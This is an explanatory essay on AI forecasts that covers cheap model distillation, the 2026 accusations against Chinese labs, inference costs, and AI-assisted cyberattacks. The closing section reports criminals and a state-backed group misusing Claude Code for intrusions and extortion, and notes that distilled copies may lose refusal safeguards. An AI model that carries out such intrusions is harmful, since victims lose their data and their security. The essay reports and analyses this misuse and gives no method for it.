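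Tests with known answers gave a very different result. One of them, Natural Questions, asks for facts found in Wikipedia, and ChatGPT scored 31% on it. Training on general conversations lowered the copies' scores, and only training on questions much like those in the test raised them.

| Base model | Before copying | After general conversations | After similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17% | 10% | 22% |
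| LLaMA 13B | 20% | 15% | 27% |

The copies had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13% of the time. The best-trained copy did so 81% of the time, almost as often as ChatGPT did on a second try. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Asked to compare two machine learning methods, a copy wrote an answer that looked like ChatGPT's but was completely wrong. Crowd workers who did not know the subject could easily miss such errors.

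Gudibande and colleagues concluded that, with the methods of the time, only an unwieldy amount of copied data or a better base model could close the gap to ChatGPT, and they recommended working on the base model. This is also an argument about cost, because it implies that nobody could get ChatGPT's abilities for a few hundred dollars. They reasoned that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pre-training and that fine-tuning mainly trains it to use that knowledge. If so, cheap copying should start to work once good base models are free.

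### Why copying reasoning worked

By January 2025 the base models were much better, and reasoning models had appeared. DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to produce about 800,000 examples and fine-tuned several of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models on them. In the same month, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues tried something similar with only 1,000 examples in *s1* (2025).

"s1: Simple test-time scaling" describes how researchers collected 59,029 questions and had a Gemini reasoning model from Google answer them. They discarded faulty examples and any question a Qwen2.5 model could already solve, then drew 1,000 of the remaining questions across 50 subject areas, favoring those with long reasoning. Fine-tuning a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters on this set took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 chip-hours. At $3 per chip-hour, that comes to about $21, not counting the cost of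 the 59,000 Gemini answers or the models that graded and sorted them.

The model scored 50% on the AIME mathematics test when trained on the 1,000 selected examples, but 36.7% with 1,000 chosen at random. Training on all 59,000 took 394 chip-hours and gained only one more of the 30 problems. A change to how the model was run helped about as much. When the model was about to stop reasoning, the software added the word "Wait", which made it continue and often correct itself.

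| Model | Copied examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with "Wait" | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| R1-Distill, 32 billion parameters | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1-Distill, 7 billion | 800,000 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | 800,000 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
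| R1 (teacher of R1-Distill) | – | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

The Gemini model that taught s1 scored 60% on the AIME, so the copy came within one problem of its teacher.

Even the larger copies were cheap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on these tokens once takes 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. On rented H100s, that costs about $640 at top speed and perhaps $1,600 at a realistic speed. Buying the tokens would cost more, about $8,800 at the $2.19 per million that DeepSeek charged for R1's output.

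The better base model is probably the main reason this worked when the copies of 2023 had failed. Qwen2.5 could already solve 84% of the MATH-500 competition problems. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that it had learned to reason in pre-training and that the 1,000 examples merely activated the ability. They graded only 53.6% of the solutions in the set as correct, which supports this view because the model can't have gained much from the answers themselves.

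Training on a strong model's written-out reasoning as well as its answers also helps, at least on easy problems. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, on output from three commercial models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it scored 3% after training on questions and answers alone and 52% to 55% after training that included the reasoning. On the harder MATH problems, the gain was much smaller, from 11% to between 12% and 16%. The untuned model scored below 1% on GSM8K, which suggests that it wasn't answering in the expected form, so some of the gain may come from learning the format. The weak MATH results again suggest that good examples can't make up for the limits of a small base model.

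The results also depend on the kind of test. A model that learns a method for solving equations can use it on new ones, but learning who sang one song doesn't help it answer a question about another. Gudibande and colleagues might have found imitation far more promising if they had tested mathematics with a base model like Qwen2.5. Their argument still holds up well, because much of the gap was closed by using a better base model, as they had recommended, and Alibaba had paid for that model.

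### The accusations of 2026

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying its Claude models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Much of the traffic targeted coding and agentic work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Anthropic argued that this kind of copying, called distillation, gives competitors powerful capabilities for a fraction of the time and cost of developing them, and makes American export controls on chips look less effective than they are. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports the controls, so it has an interest in these arguments being accepted.

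In Interconnects, Lambert estimated that the exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. He thought this was enough to make a real difference, since the comparable fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. At those prices, the exchanges would have cost between about $0.5 million and $6 million in total, which is cheap for a company that trains large models but too expensive for a student project.

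Lambert dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible, but by his own estimate of their length, they contain 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens. The upper end is close to the amount Epoch AI thinks was enough to distill R1. Lambert also says that the number of tokens is a crude measure of the exchanges' effect.

American officials made similar accusations in July about Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reports that researchers said there was no evidence for the accusations, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. On September 8 three American security agencies made a broader accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026) names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused.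 It calls distillation the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement", and says the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The agencies advised American companies to look for such copying, share what they find and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers.

The advisory also calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it omits the cost of copied data. But at least eight of the twelve models it says V3 and R1 were trained to copy, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after R1. Only later versions could have been trained on their outputs, and the $5.6 million never covered those versions. The copied data may also have cost little. At the Claude prices above, all 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would have cost less than $60,000.

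DeepSeek had said in the *DeepSeek-R1* paper that V3's pre-training data came from ordinary web pages and e-books. It said that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not included such text on purpose. This covers only pre-training, while the accusations mostly concern the later stages of training.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the advisory, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and attributed China's progress to self-reliance. The commerce ministry also called them groundless and defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. Chen and Li report in the state-run Global Times (*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*,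 2026) that the ministry threatened to retaliate if the United States acted against Chinese companies on these grounds. The ministry's defense of distillation does not address whether these companies broke the terms of service.

### How much copying explains

Several people who know the technique well doubt that copying explains much of China's progress. Beren argues that developers use copied data mostly to give a model a start, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning, when the model has to learn from its own attempts and another model's are a poor substitute. Lambert adds that generating those attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, so a developer that copies still needs most of that compute.

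R1-Zero is good evidence that a model can do without initial training on copied output, because it skipped that step. It scored almost as high as R1 on the AIME and beat it on GPQA Diamond, by 75.8% to 71.5%. It was worse than R1 at following instructions and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Its base model had seen some of OpenAI's output on the web, so even this experiment involved some copying.

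In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert writes that distillation is losing importance as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. He says distillation helps most when a developer enters a new field without examples of its own. He also reports that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that a smaller one sometimes works better. He thinks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have much effect on Kimi K3. The September advisory says Moonshot took "significant" data from Fable 5 for K3, but neither source gives enough detail to settle how much it mattered.

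Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, sees distillation as a way to make up for missing data. After visiting China, he reports in *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that the country has no equivalent of the American companies that sell expert-written examples. He argues that independent developers such as Moonshot therefore distill, while those inside large technology companies can use data from their other businesses. He expects that ending distillation would set some developers back only temporarily, because a data industry is not hard to build. The advisory's claims about Alibaba, if true, weaken his distinction, since Alibaba has many other businesses.

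In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can offset a several-fold gap in compute spending, but not one this large. If "several-fold" means a factor of 3 to 5, distillation is equivalent to roughly 1 to 1.5 years of algorithmic progress at the threefold annual rate measured for language models. That would be a large advantage, but not the main part of a company's development.

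This estimate is more plausible than either extreme, but it rests on scattered comparisons. A convincing test would require training the same model with and without copied data, through all the later stages, and none of these developers has published one. Public evidence doesn't yet support either the agencies' claim that copying is the core of these companies' work or the claim that losing access would hardly matter.

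### What the copies lack

The R1 copies show that small models keep some abilities far better than others. The smallest copy, with 1.5 billion parameters, did as well on MATH-500 as the original Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion. On GPQA Diamond, which requires more knowledge of science, it scored 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from random guessing. The 7-billion-parameter copy was the smallest to match the Qwen2.5 model there. So on these tests, matching that model took about one-twentieth of its parameters for mathematics and more than one-fifth for science. Running costs fall by less than model size, because the copies write out long reasoning before they answer.

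Much less is known about how well copies perform outside benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, people preferred GPT-5 to its small version, GPT-5-mini, in only 56% of comparisons, but this kind of evidence misled people in 2023, when crowd workers failed to notice factual mistakes. OpenAI's mini models do tend to be worse at recalling knowledge, and Epoch AI also has the impression that distilled models are more brittle. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues write that distillation can leave models less able to handle complex or novel tasks, but they give this as a reason for their study, not as a finding.

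Anthropic warns that copies are also unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards against misuse in areas such as biological weapons. But Gudibande and colleagues had earlier found that their copies learned from ChatGPT to decline toxic requests. Training data may explain the difference. They used ordinary conversations, which include refusals, while a copier who collects only coding and reasoning tasks would have few refusals to train on.

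Distillation has clearly made it cheap to copy a teacher model's style, its performance on narrow tasks, and its step-by-step reasoning in fields where the base model already has the knowledge. Broad factual knowledge is still expensive to copy because it has to come from pre-training. Agentic coding, which the Chinese developers allegedly wanted most, is somewhere in between. Much of it consists of procedures that a student model can imitate, but no public experiment shows how much of the teacher's ability can be copied this way.

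### Whether a copier can lead

In September the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distill American models. Gudibande and colleagues had likewise written that the teacher's abilities roughly limit those of a copy. This is close to true for pure imitation, and s1 scored slightly below its teacher on the AIME.

But hardly any developer stops at imitation. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus. He believes this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from versions of Opus. A student model can also learn from several teacher models with different strengths, and reinforcement learning can then make it better than all of them in areas where a program can check the answers.

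Time is a bigger obstacle. A copier can't start until the teacher model is on sale, and while it collects data and trains, the teacher's developer is working on the next model. A developer can lengthen this delay by keeping its best model private or selling it only to selected customers. Lambert doubts that leading developers will stop selling general access soon, and even if they did, strong open-weight models would still be available as teachers.

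A company that copies other models has to make its own discoveries to take the lead, and making them is expensive. MiniMax and Z.ai, both accused of copying, still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs.

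## Running costs said to rule out wide use

Inference costs recur with every use, so a capability can exist and still be too expensive for most people. Technology executives worried about this in early 2023, when search companies began adding chatbots. The worry returned in late 2024, when a reasoning model used thousands of dollars' worth of compute on a single puzzle.

### Chatbots in web search

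In February 2023, Google was under pressure to put a chatbot in its search engine because Microsoft was adding one to Bing. John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Dastin and Nellis (2023), in *For tech giants, AI like Bing and Bard poses billion-dollar search problem*, also reported analysts' estimates. Morgan Stanley estimated that Google's annual costs could rise by $6 billion by 2024 if a chatbot gave 50-word answers to half of all searches. SemiAnalysis estimated $3 billion, a figure lowered by Google's use of its own AI chips.

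These estimates differ more than they appear to. Morgan Stanley put the cost of an ordinary search at a fifth of a cent, so Hennessy's ratio implies about two cents per exchange. That fits Altman's statement that a ChatGPT conversation cost a couple of cents or more. Google handled 3.3 trillion searches in 2022. If half of them had cost two cents each, they would have added about $30 billion to Google's costs, half of Alphabet's net income that year. Spread over the same searches, Morgan Stanley's $6 billion is only 0.36 cents extra per search, probably because Morgan Stanley assumed such short answers.

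The people Reuters spoke to also disagreed about how much the cost mattered. One anonymous senior executive said this kind of AI was still too expensive to offer to millions of consumers. Paul Daugherty of the consulting firm Accenture gave cost and accuracy as the two reasons the largest companies had not released chatbots overnight. Hennessy called inference costs "a couple year problem at worst". Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expected new users and advertising to bring in more than the answers cost.

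Google at first avoided some of the expense by running its chatbot Bard on a smaller version of its language model. After that, costs fell about as fast as Hennessy had predicted. Google (2024) reported in October that the cost of queries with AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had dropped by more than 90% in eighteen months, although the model behind them had doubled in size. This means the cost fell by a factor of at least 4.6 a year. If an AI answer had started out ten times as expensive as a search, the two would have cost about the same by then.

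The later figures also give only relative changes in cost. Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) mentions another reduction since the switch to the Gemini 3 model, which Search Engine Journal quotes as more than 30%. In July 2026, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that answers in AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, had never been cheaper to produce. These percentages can't be combined into a total reduction, because the periods they cover aren't consecutive and each new model may have raised the cost before engineers lowered it again. Google still doesn't report its AI figures separately, as The Decoder points out, so outsiders can't calculate what an AI answer costs today.

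The number of users is better documented. AI Overviews had more than 2 billion monthly users by mid-2025, according to Ammon News' *Google's AI Overviews reach over 2 billion monthly users*, and AI Mode had passed 1 billion a year later. Many people see the summaries without asking for them, so the first number is better evidence of what Google can afford than of what people want. But the unnamed executive's 2023 claim was about affordability, and it failed in less than two and a half years. It was already doubtful when it was made, since Microsoft had begun rolling out the new Bing to millions of people.

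Users of these services mostly pay nothing, so Alphabet bears the cost and has to recover it through advertising. TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026) reports that AI Mode earns less per query than ordinary search. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, gave this as one reason search revenue growth fell from 17% in the second quarter of 2026 to 12% in the third. He also said most AI Mode queries are ones people would not otherwise have made, which means their cost comes on top of that of ordinary searches.

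Alphabet can afford this cost. Its third-quarter operating income rose 30% to $40.6 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). At that rate, even the $30 billion a year implied by Hennessy's ratio would take less than a fifth of its annual operating income. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on data centers and other investments that quarter, more than its operations brought in, but part of that capacity serves cloud customers.

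A company without Google's profits is less able to absorb the running costs of AI. Richard Socher, who ran the small search engine You.com, told Reuters in 2023 that AI chat and similar tools had raised the company's expenses by 30% to 50%.

### OpenAI's o3 and the ARC puzzles

The cost problem looked much worse for reasoning models, which can write thousands of pages before they answer, than for search, where answers are short. The best-known example is OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a test that uses puzzles with small colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, but AI systems scored below 20% until 2024.

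That December ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested a preview version of o3 at OpenAI's request. The model solved 76% of the puzzles with limited compute and 88% with 172 times as much, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). In the more expensive setting, it made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and wrote about 43 million words along the way.

OpenAI never published the price. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* reports that ARC Prize first estimated about $3,400 per puzzle for the 88% run, then raised its estimate to as much as $30,000 after switching to the prices of o1-pro, OpenAI's most expensive model at the time. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) uses a figure of about $4,500. Dividing these estimates by 172 gives $20 to $174 per puzzle for the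 cheaper run.

Customers couldn't buy this performance at any price. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, and OpenAI indicated that it would not offer as much compute per question as the preview had used. In ARC Prize's tests, the released model scored 53% at the medium setting and often returned no answer at the high setting.

The price of a similar score then collapsed.

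| System | Date | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle | Basis of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, high compute | Dec. 2024 | 88% | $3,400–$30,000 | estimates |
| o3-preview, low compute | Dec. 2024 | 76% | $20–$174 | estimates |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec. 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 | list price |
| Gemini 3 Flash | by Feb. 2026 | 84.7% | $0.17 | list price |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb. 2026 | 93.0% | $1.88 | list price |

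The later rows come from Vahdati and colleagues, who used ARC Prize's leaderboard. The leaderboard's costs for models on sale should reflect list prices, though it also contains some hardware estimates. Every comparison with o3-preview therefore compares a price that customers pay with an estimate. OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 Pro matched o3-preview's performance at about 390 times lower cost, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. That factor is consistent with the $4,500 estimate. With the other two estimates, it would be about 290 or 2,600.

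Each of these drops is far larger than the 5- to 10-fold annual decline that studies of inference prices suggest. Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of the 390-fold drop to less parallel sampling, since newer systems no longer make a thousand attempts at every puzzle. Most of o3's cost came from using brute force to gain the last 12 percentage points. The $3,400 was the cost of one wasteful method of reaching 88%, and better methods appeared within a year.

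The low-compute run is a fairer starting point. Within fourteen months, Gemini 3 Flash beat its score by almost nine points at 120 to 1,000 times lower cost. Training on similar puzzles may explain some of that improvement, and Vahdati and colleagues say they cannot separate such effects from better reasoning. But o3-preview had that advantage too, since OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. Newer models also do much better on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, where the released o3 scored below 3% and Opus 4.6 scored 68.8%. Familiarity with the old puzzles is therefore unlikely to explain the whole decline in cost.

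Some results from the summer of 2026 are cheaper still but don't match o3's score. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, at its lowest setting, solved 34.2% of the puzzles for 4 cents each, and the price cut of July 30 brought this down to less than a cent. In *BDH-CQ*, Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) got 29.5% for 0.07 cents of hardware time, using a tiny model that only does ARC-style puzzles. The cost of such a specialized model is weak evidence of what general reasoning costs.

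The highest scores still cost extra. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 96% on ARC-AGI-1 at $7.17 per puzzle, nearly four times what Opus 4.6 cost for 93%. It also set the ARC-AGI-2 record of 84.6%, at $13.62 per puzzle. That is much less than o3's record cost on easier puzzles, but the comparison excludes very expensive systems. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, according to its notes. For the 100 puzzles in the ARC-AGI-1 test, that limit is about $100 per puzzle, so a repeat of o3's run would not appear.

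### Ord's case that the cost will last

The philosopher Toby Ord drew a more general lesson from o3 in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025). Training models much larger than GPT-4 had reportedly brought only modest gains, while OpenAI's reasoning models were improving by using more compute on each question. Ord asked what would follow if most additional compute went into running models instead of training them.

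He offered a rule of thumb. If progress is measured in factors of ten, called orders of magnitude,

effective gain = gain in pre-training compute + 0.7 × gain in inference compute.

By this rule, a model that uses 100 times as much inference compute performs as if its pre-training had used about 25 times as much (10¹·⁴). A larger training run is paid for once, but the extra inference makes every answer up to 100 times as expensive. The same chips can then run only 1% as many copies of the model.

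Ord concluded that the first AI systems to match people at a job might cost more than those people's wages. He saw an advantage in this, because researchers could study such systems and political leaders could see them demonstrated before they changed the economy. He also expected access to become less equal. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalled Andy Warhol's remark that the president drinks the same Coke as everybody else. Ord thought this kind of equality was over for AI, since OpenAI had introduced a subscription at ten times the usual price.

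The argument also applies to open-weight models, since downloading one saves only the training cost. If inference is the larger expense, the download is worth less to honest users and less dangerous in the hands of malicious ones. The same is true of weights stolen from a closed model.

Ord also describes a way to avoid the recurring cost. A developer can let a model reason at length, train a new model to give the same answers without the reasoning, and repeat. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. Its rating was 5,185, far above human level, when it searched through possible moves, and it still reached 3,055, about the strength of a professional, without searching. Training had turned much of the cost of searching into a one-time expense. Ord was unsure whether this would work for language models. The distilled copies of R1 avoid only part of the recurring cost, since they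 still write out their reasoning.

Eight months later Ord published a more cautious version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. In the earlier essay, Ord had written that inference scaling would lower the importance of open weights and "derail" regulation based on training compute. In the new version, Ord writes that it would "somewhat" lower their importance and "potentially undermine" such regulation. Ord also raised the level at which training might stall, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

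The most important change is a caveat about misuse. In the new version, Ord points out that somebody who wants information on biological or chemical weapons needs good answers to only a few questions. Such a person can afford a lot of inference on each one, so more models become capable enough to be dangerous. For these users, inference scaling makes open weights more of a concern, and Ord repeats the caveat when he discusses open-weight models.

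### Epoch AI's reply

Jean-Stanislas Denain replied to Ord for Epoch AI in February 2026. He agreed that harder tasks tend to need longer outputs and that customers pay for these every time. But he doubted that the costs would stay high, because Ord's data covered only models that were the best available at release. A year later, a cheaper model can often do the same work.

Denain's example is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December GPT-5.2, on a low setting, needed about 5 million. Token use fell by a factor of 8.6, but GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell only by a factor of 3. Over eight months, that works out to a factor of about 5.2 a year, near the bottom of the 5- to 10-fold range that Denain considers typical.

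This decline is much slower than the one on ARC, and the starting points probably explain a good part of the difference. OpenAI's o4-mini was already a cheap model in April 2025, while o3-preview had used about as much compute as anyone could use on a puzzle. Ord is writing about the first system to reach a new level, which may well be wasteful, so the ARC example, where the cost fell faster, is closer to his case.

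Ord and Denain also disagreed about how much reinforcement learning can achieve. In OpenAI's chart for o1, using 100 times more inference compute raises the score on the AIME mathematics test from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raises it about half as far, from 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training would take two 100-fold increases, or 10,000 times as much compute. Ord inferred that reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for inference compute. Denain called the evidence thin because the chart has few data points and no numbers on its compute axis. He also cited a study in which a newer training method improved more than twice as steeply with compute as an older one. If training becomes more efficient, developers can rely less on long answers.

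### What Ord's answer adds

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), an online discussion of his essays, Ord did not respond to Denain's reply, which appeared on the day of the thread's last comments. He still expected costs to matter because every kind of scaling needs exponentially more compute for steady gains, so the boost from adding compute should weaken, perhaps by half. He expected an appreciable slowdown from 2027 onward. Benchmarks might not show it, because a score can keep rising while the cost of achieving it rises very steeply.

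Ord's reply to other critics also applies to Denain's point. Many subscribers pay less than a dollar a day for AI, and Ord thinks typical consumers would pay at most about ten dollars a day in the near future. Companies could therefore raise the cost of each query tenfold, but only once. After that, they could add inference only as fast as it gets cheaper, which Ord estimates is about threefold a year. On this view, falling prices don't make the best AI affordable, because developers spend every saving on longer reasoning.

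One objection is that a model able to do a week's work is worth far more to a customer than one that answers questions. In the same discussion, Ben West pointed to OpenAI's claim that its revenue had tripled each year along with its compute. Ord suspected the reverse, that higher revenue was paying for more compute. Both effects are probably at work, and the matching growth in revenue and compute isn't enough to separate them.

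Ord and Denain mostly describe different things. Denain is right about any fixed capability, and the ARC results support him more strongly than his own example does. Ord is also right that the frontier can stay expensive, which fits the MIT finding that the price of running the best model rises each year. His starting assumption has held up less well, because developers have not stopped scaling pre-training. Pichai said in July 2026 that Google had begun its most ambitious pre-training run yet, and Ord himself now expects a mixture of pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference.

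His claim about open weights has mixed support. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* describes a system from July 2026 that used an open-weight model to solve 67% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at $0.62 per puzzle. Running costs therefore did not rule out this level of performance. But Gemini 3 Flash scored much higher at about a quarter of the price, so most customers had no reason to prefer the open-weight system.

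### A task that costs $50,000

Denain imagines that the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model charges $50,000 for the job. At the fastest rate of price decline in his range, the job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. The formula from the first section shows how long the wait would be for other budgets and rates. The slowest rate in the table is roughly Ord's.

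| Budget for one use | Price falls 10-fold a year | 5-fold | 3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 5 months | 7 months | 10 months |
| $5,000 | 1.0 years | 1.4 years | 2.1 years |
| $500 | 2.0 years | 2.9 years | 4.2 years |
| $20 | 3.4 years | 4.9 years | 7.1 years |

If a programmer would do the job for $20,000, the AI would cost more than the person for less than a year, even at Ord's rate. Ord hoped researchers and governments could use that time. Each tenfold increase in the starting price would add only between one and two years. For the delay to last a decade with costs falling fivefold a year, the first system would have to cost ten million times as much as the person it replaces.

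The dates could be too early or too late. The steep early fall in prices would shorten the waits, while the cost of checking the finished interface would lengthen them. Shortages could also keep prices up. Pichai said in July that Google could not supply as much AI capacity as its customers wanted.

The delay matters most to people who need the task done often and cheaply. A company that wants it done 1,000 times a year would have to pay $50 million at the initial price, so it would probably wait. A year later the same work would cost $5 million to $10 million, which might be worthwhile. Households wait longest, and by the time they can afford this task, richer customers will have moved on to harder ones. Ord's worry about unequal access therefore remains valid even if every price falls as quickly as Denain expects.

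A high price per use limits how often people can use a capability much more than it limits who can use it once. A group that needs the task done only once may face no delay, since many companies, and some criminals, could pay $50,000 on the first day.

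## Advanced cyberattacks as the preserve of well-funded groups

On January 24, 2024, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's computer security agency, published a forecast for the next two years. Even if some criminals could pay for a single use, the agency expected the need for money, skill and data to keep most attackers from the most advanced uses of AI.

### What the NCSC predicted

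The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* said that more sophisticated uses of AI were "highly likely to be restricted to" attackers with good training data, resources, and expertise in both AI and hacking. It said more advanced uses were "unlikely to be realised before 2025". On the probability scale British government analysts share, "highly likely" means 80–90% and "unlikely" means 25–35%.

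The NCSC's argument was only partly about cost. It named expertise, equipment, time and money as barriers, but thought the biggest one was data. It reasoned that an AI model would need training on good examples to write malware that gets past security filters, and that some highly capable states might have enough of them. It assumed that a serious attacker would have to train a model. For simpler jobs such as phishing emails, the NCSC thought publicly available models were already good enough.

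The first prediction would fail if a group without much money, data or expertise used AI for something sophisticated. A documented advanced attack in 2024 would count against the second. The deadline is vague because the forecast covers two years but limits several statements "to 2025". The NCSC also did not define "sophisticated". Its related claim about malware is easier to check. It wrote that help with malware was highly likely to go only to attackers who were already capable, but its own summary table contradicts this by listing a moderate boost for novices in the same area, from a low base.

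The NCSC also saw a realistic possibility that these barriers would matter less as better models spread. It thought capable groups would almost certainly sell AI hacking tools to anyone willing to pay.

In May 2025 the NCSC published a second forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It still expected only highly capable states with enough investment, data and expertise to reach the "full potential" of AI in advanced operations. But it now expected most other groups to use or adapt commercial and open-source models, and thought it highly likely that AI tools would enable more groups to break into computers. It considered fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027, because skilled people would still have to take part, but warned that technical surprise was likely.

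### The price of finding a flaw

Three months later DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair security flaws without human help. Seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws. They found 54 of these and 18 real flaws, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and noted that companies pay outside researchers from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting a flaw.

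DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that the $152 is the cost per success, not per flaw, and a team could score separate successes for proving a flaw, fixing it and assessing a bug report. The seven teams together spent $359,000 on computation, including $82,000 on language models, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws. That is probably too high an estimate for a single team, since all seven were searching the same code and the average team spent only about $51,000.

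These figures exclude the two years of development, but all seven teams agreed to publish their software, so later users don't have to pay for that work. The contest rewarded defense, and a system that finds and fixes a flaw can't necessarily carry out an attack. Still, the contest shows that by August 2025 an organization with $50,000 could afford an automated search for flaws in important software.

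### Two attackers in 2025

That same month, Anthropic reported that a criminal, apparently working alone, had used its programming tool Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Anthropic did not say what the criminal paid for Claude, but the most expensive individual subscription cost $200 a month at the time. In the same report, Anthropic described another criminal who sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and apparently could not have written a working version without Claude.

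In November 2025 Anthropic reported a more ambitious operation. It believed a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to target about thirty organizations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also made mistakes that hindered the attackers, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret.

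The state-backed group is the kind of attacker the NCSC had in mind, but it used a commercial product instead of training a model on a private collection of malware. The lone criminal fits the prediction less well, since extorting 17 organizations would normally take a team. Both accounts come from the company whose product the attackers misused, and outsiders could check few of the details.

### Claude Mythos Preview

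On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said it would not offer to the general public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. Anthropic said the model had found nearly all the flaws without human guidance.

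*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic limited access to the model mainly because it could also turn the flaws it found into complete attacks. Epoch AI, which compared models on about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, likewise considers this ability a major advance.

Eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, got access along with more than 40 other organizations so that they could repair their software first. Anthropic gave them up to $100 million in free use. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best public model.

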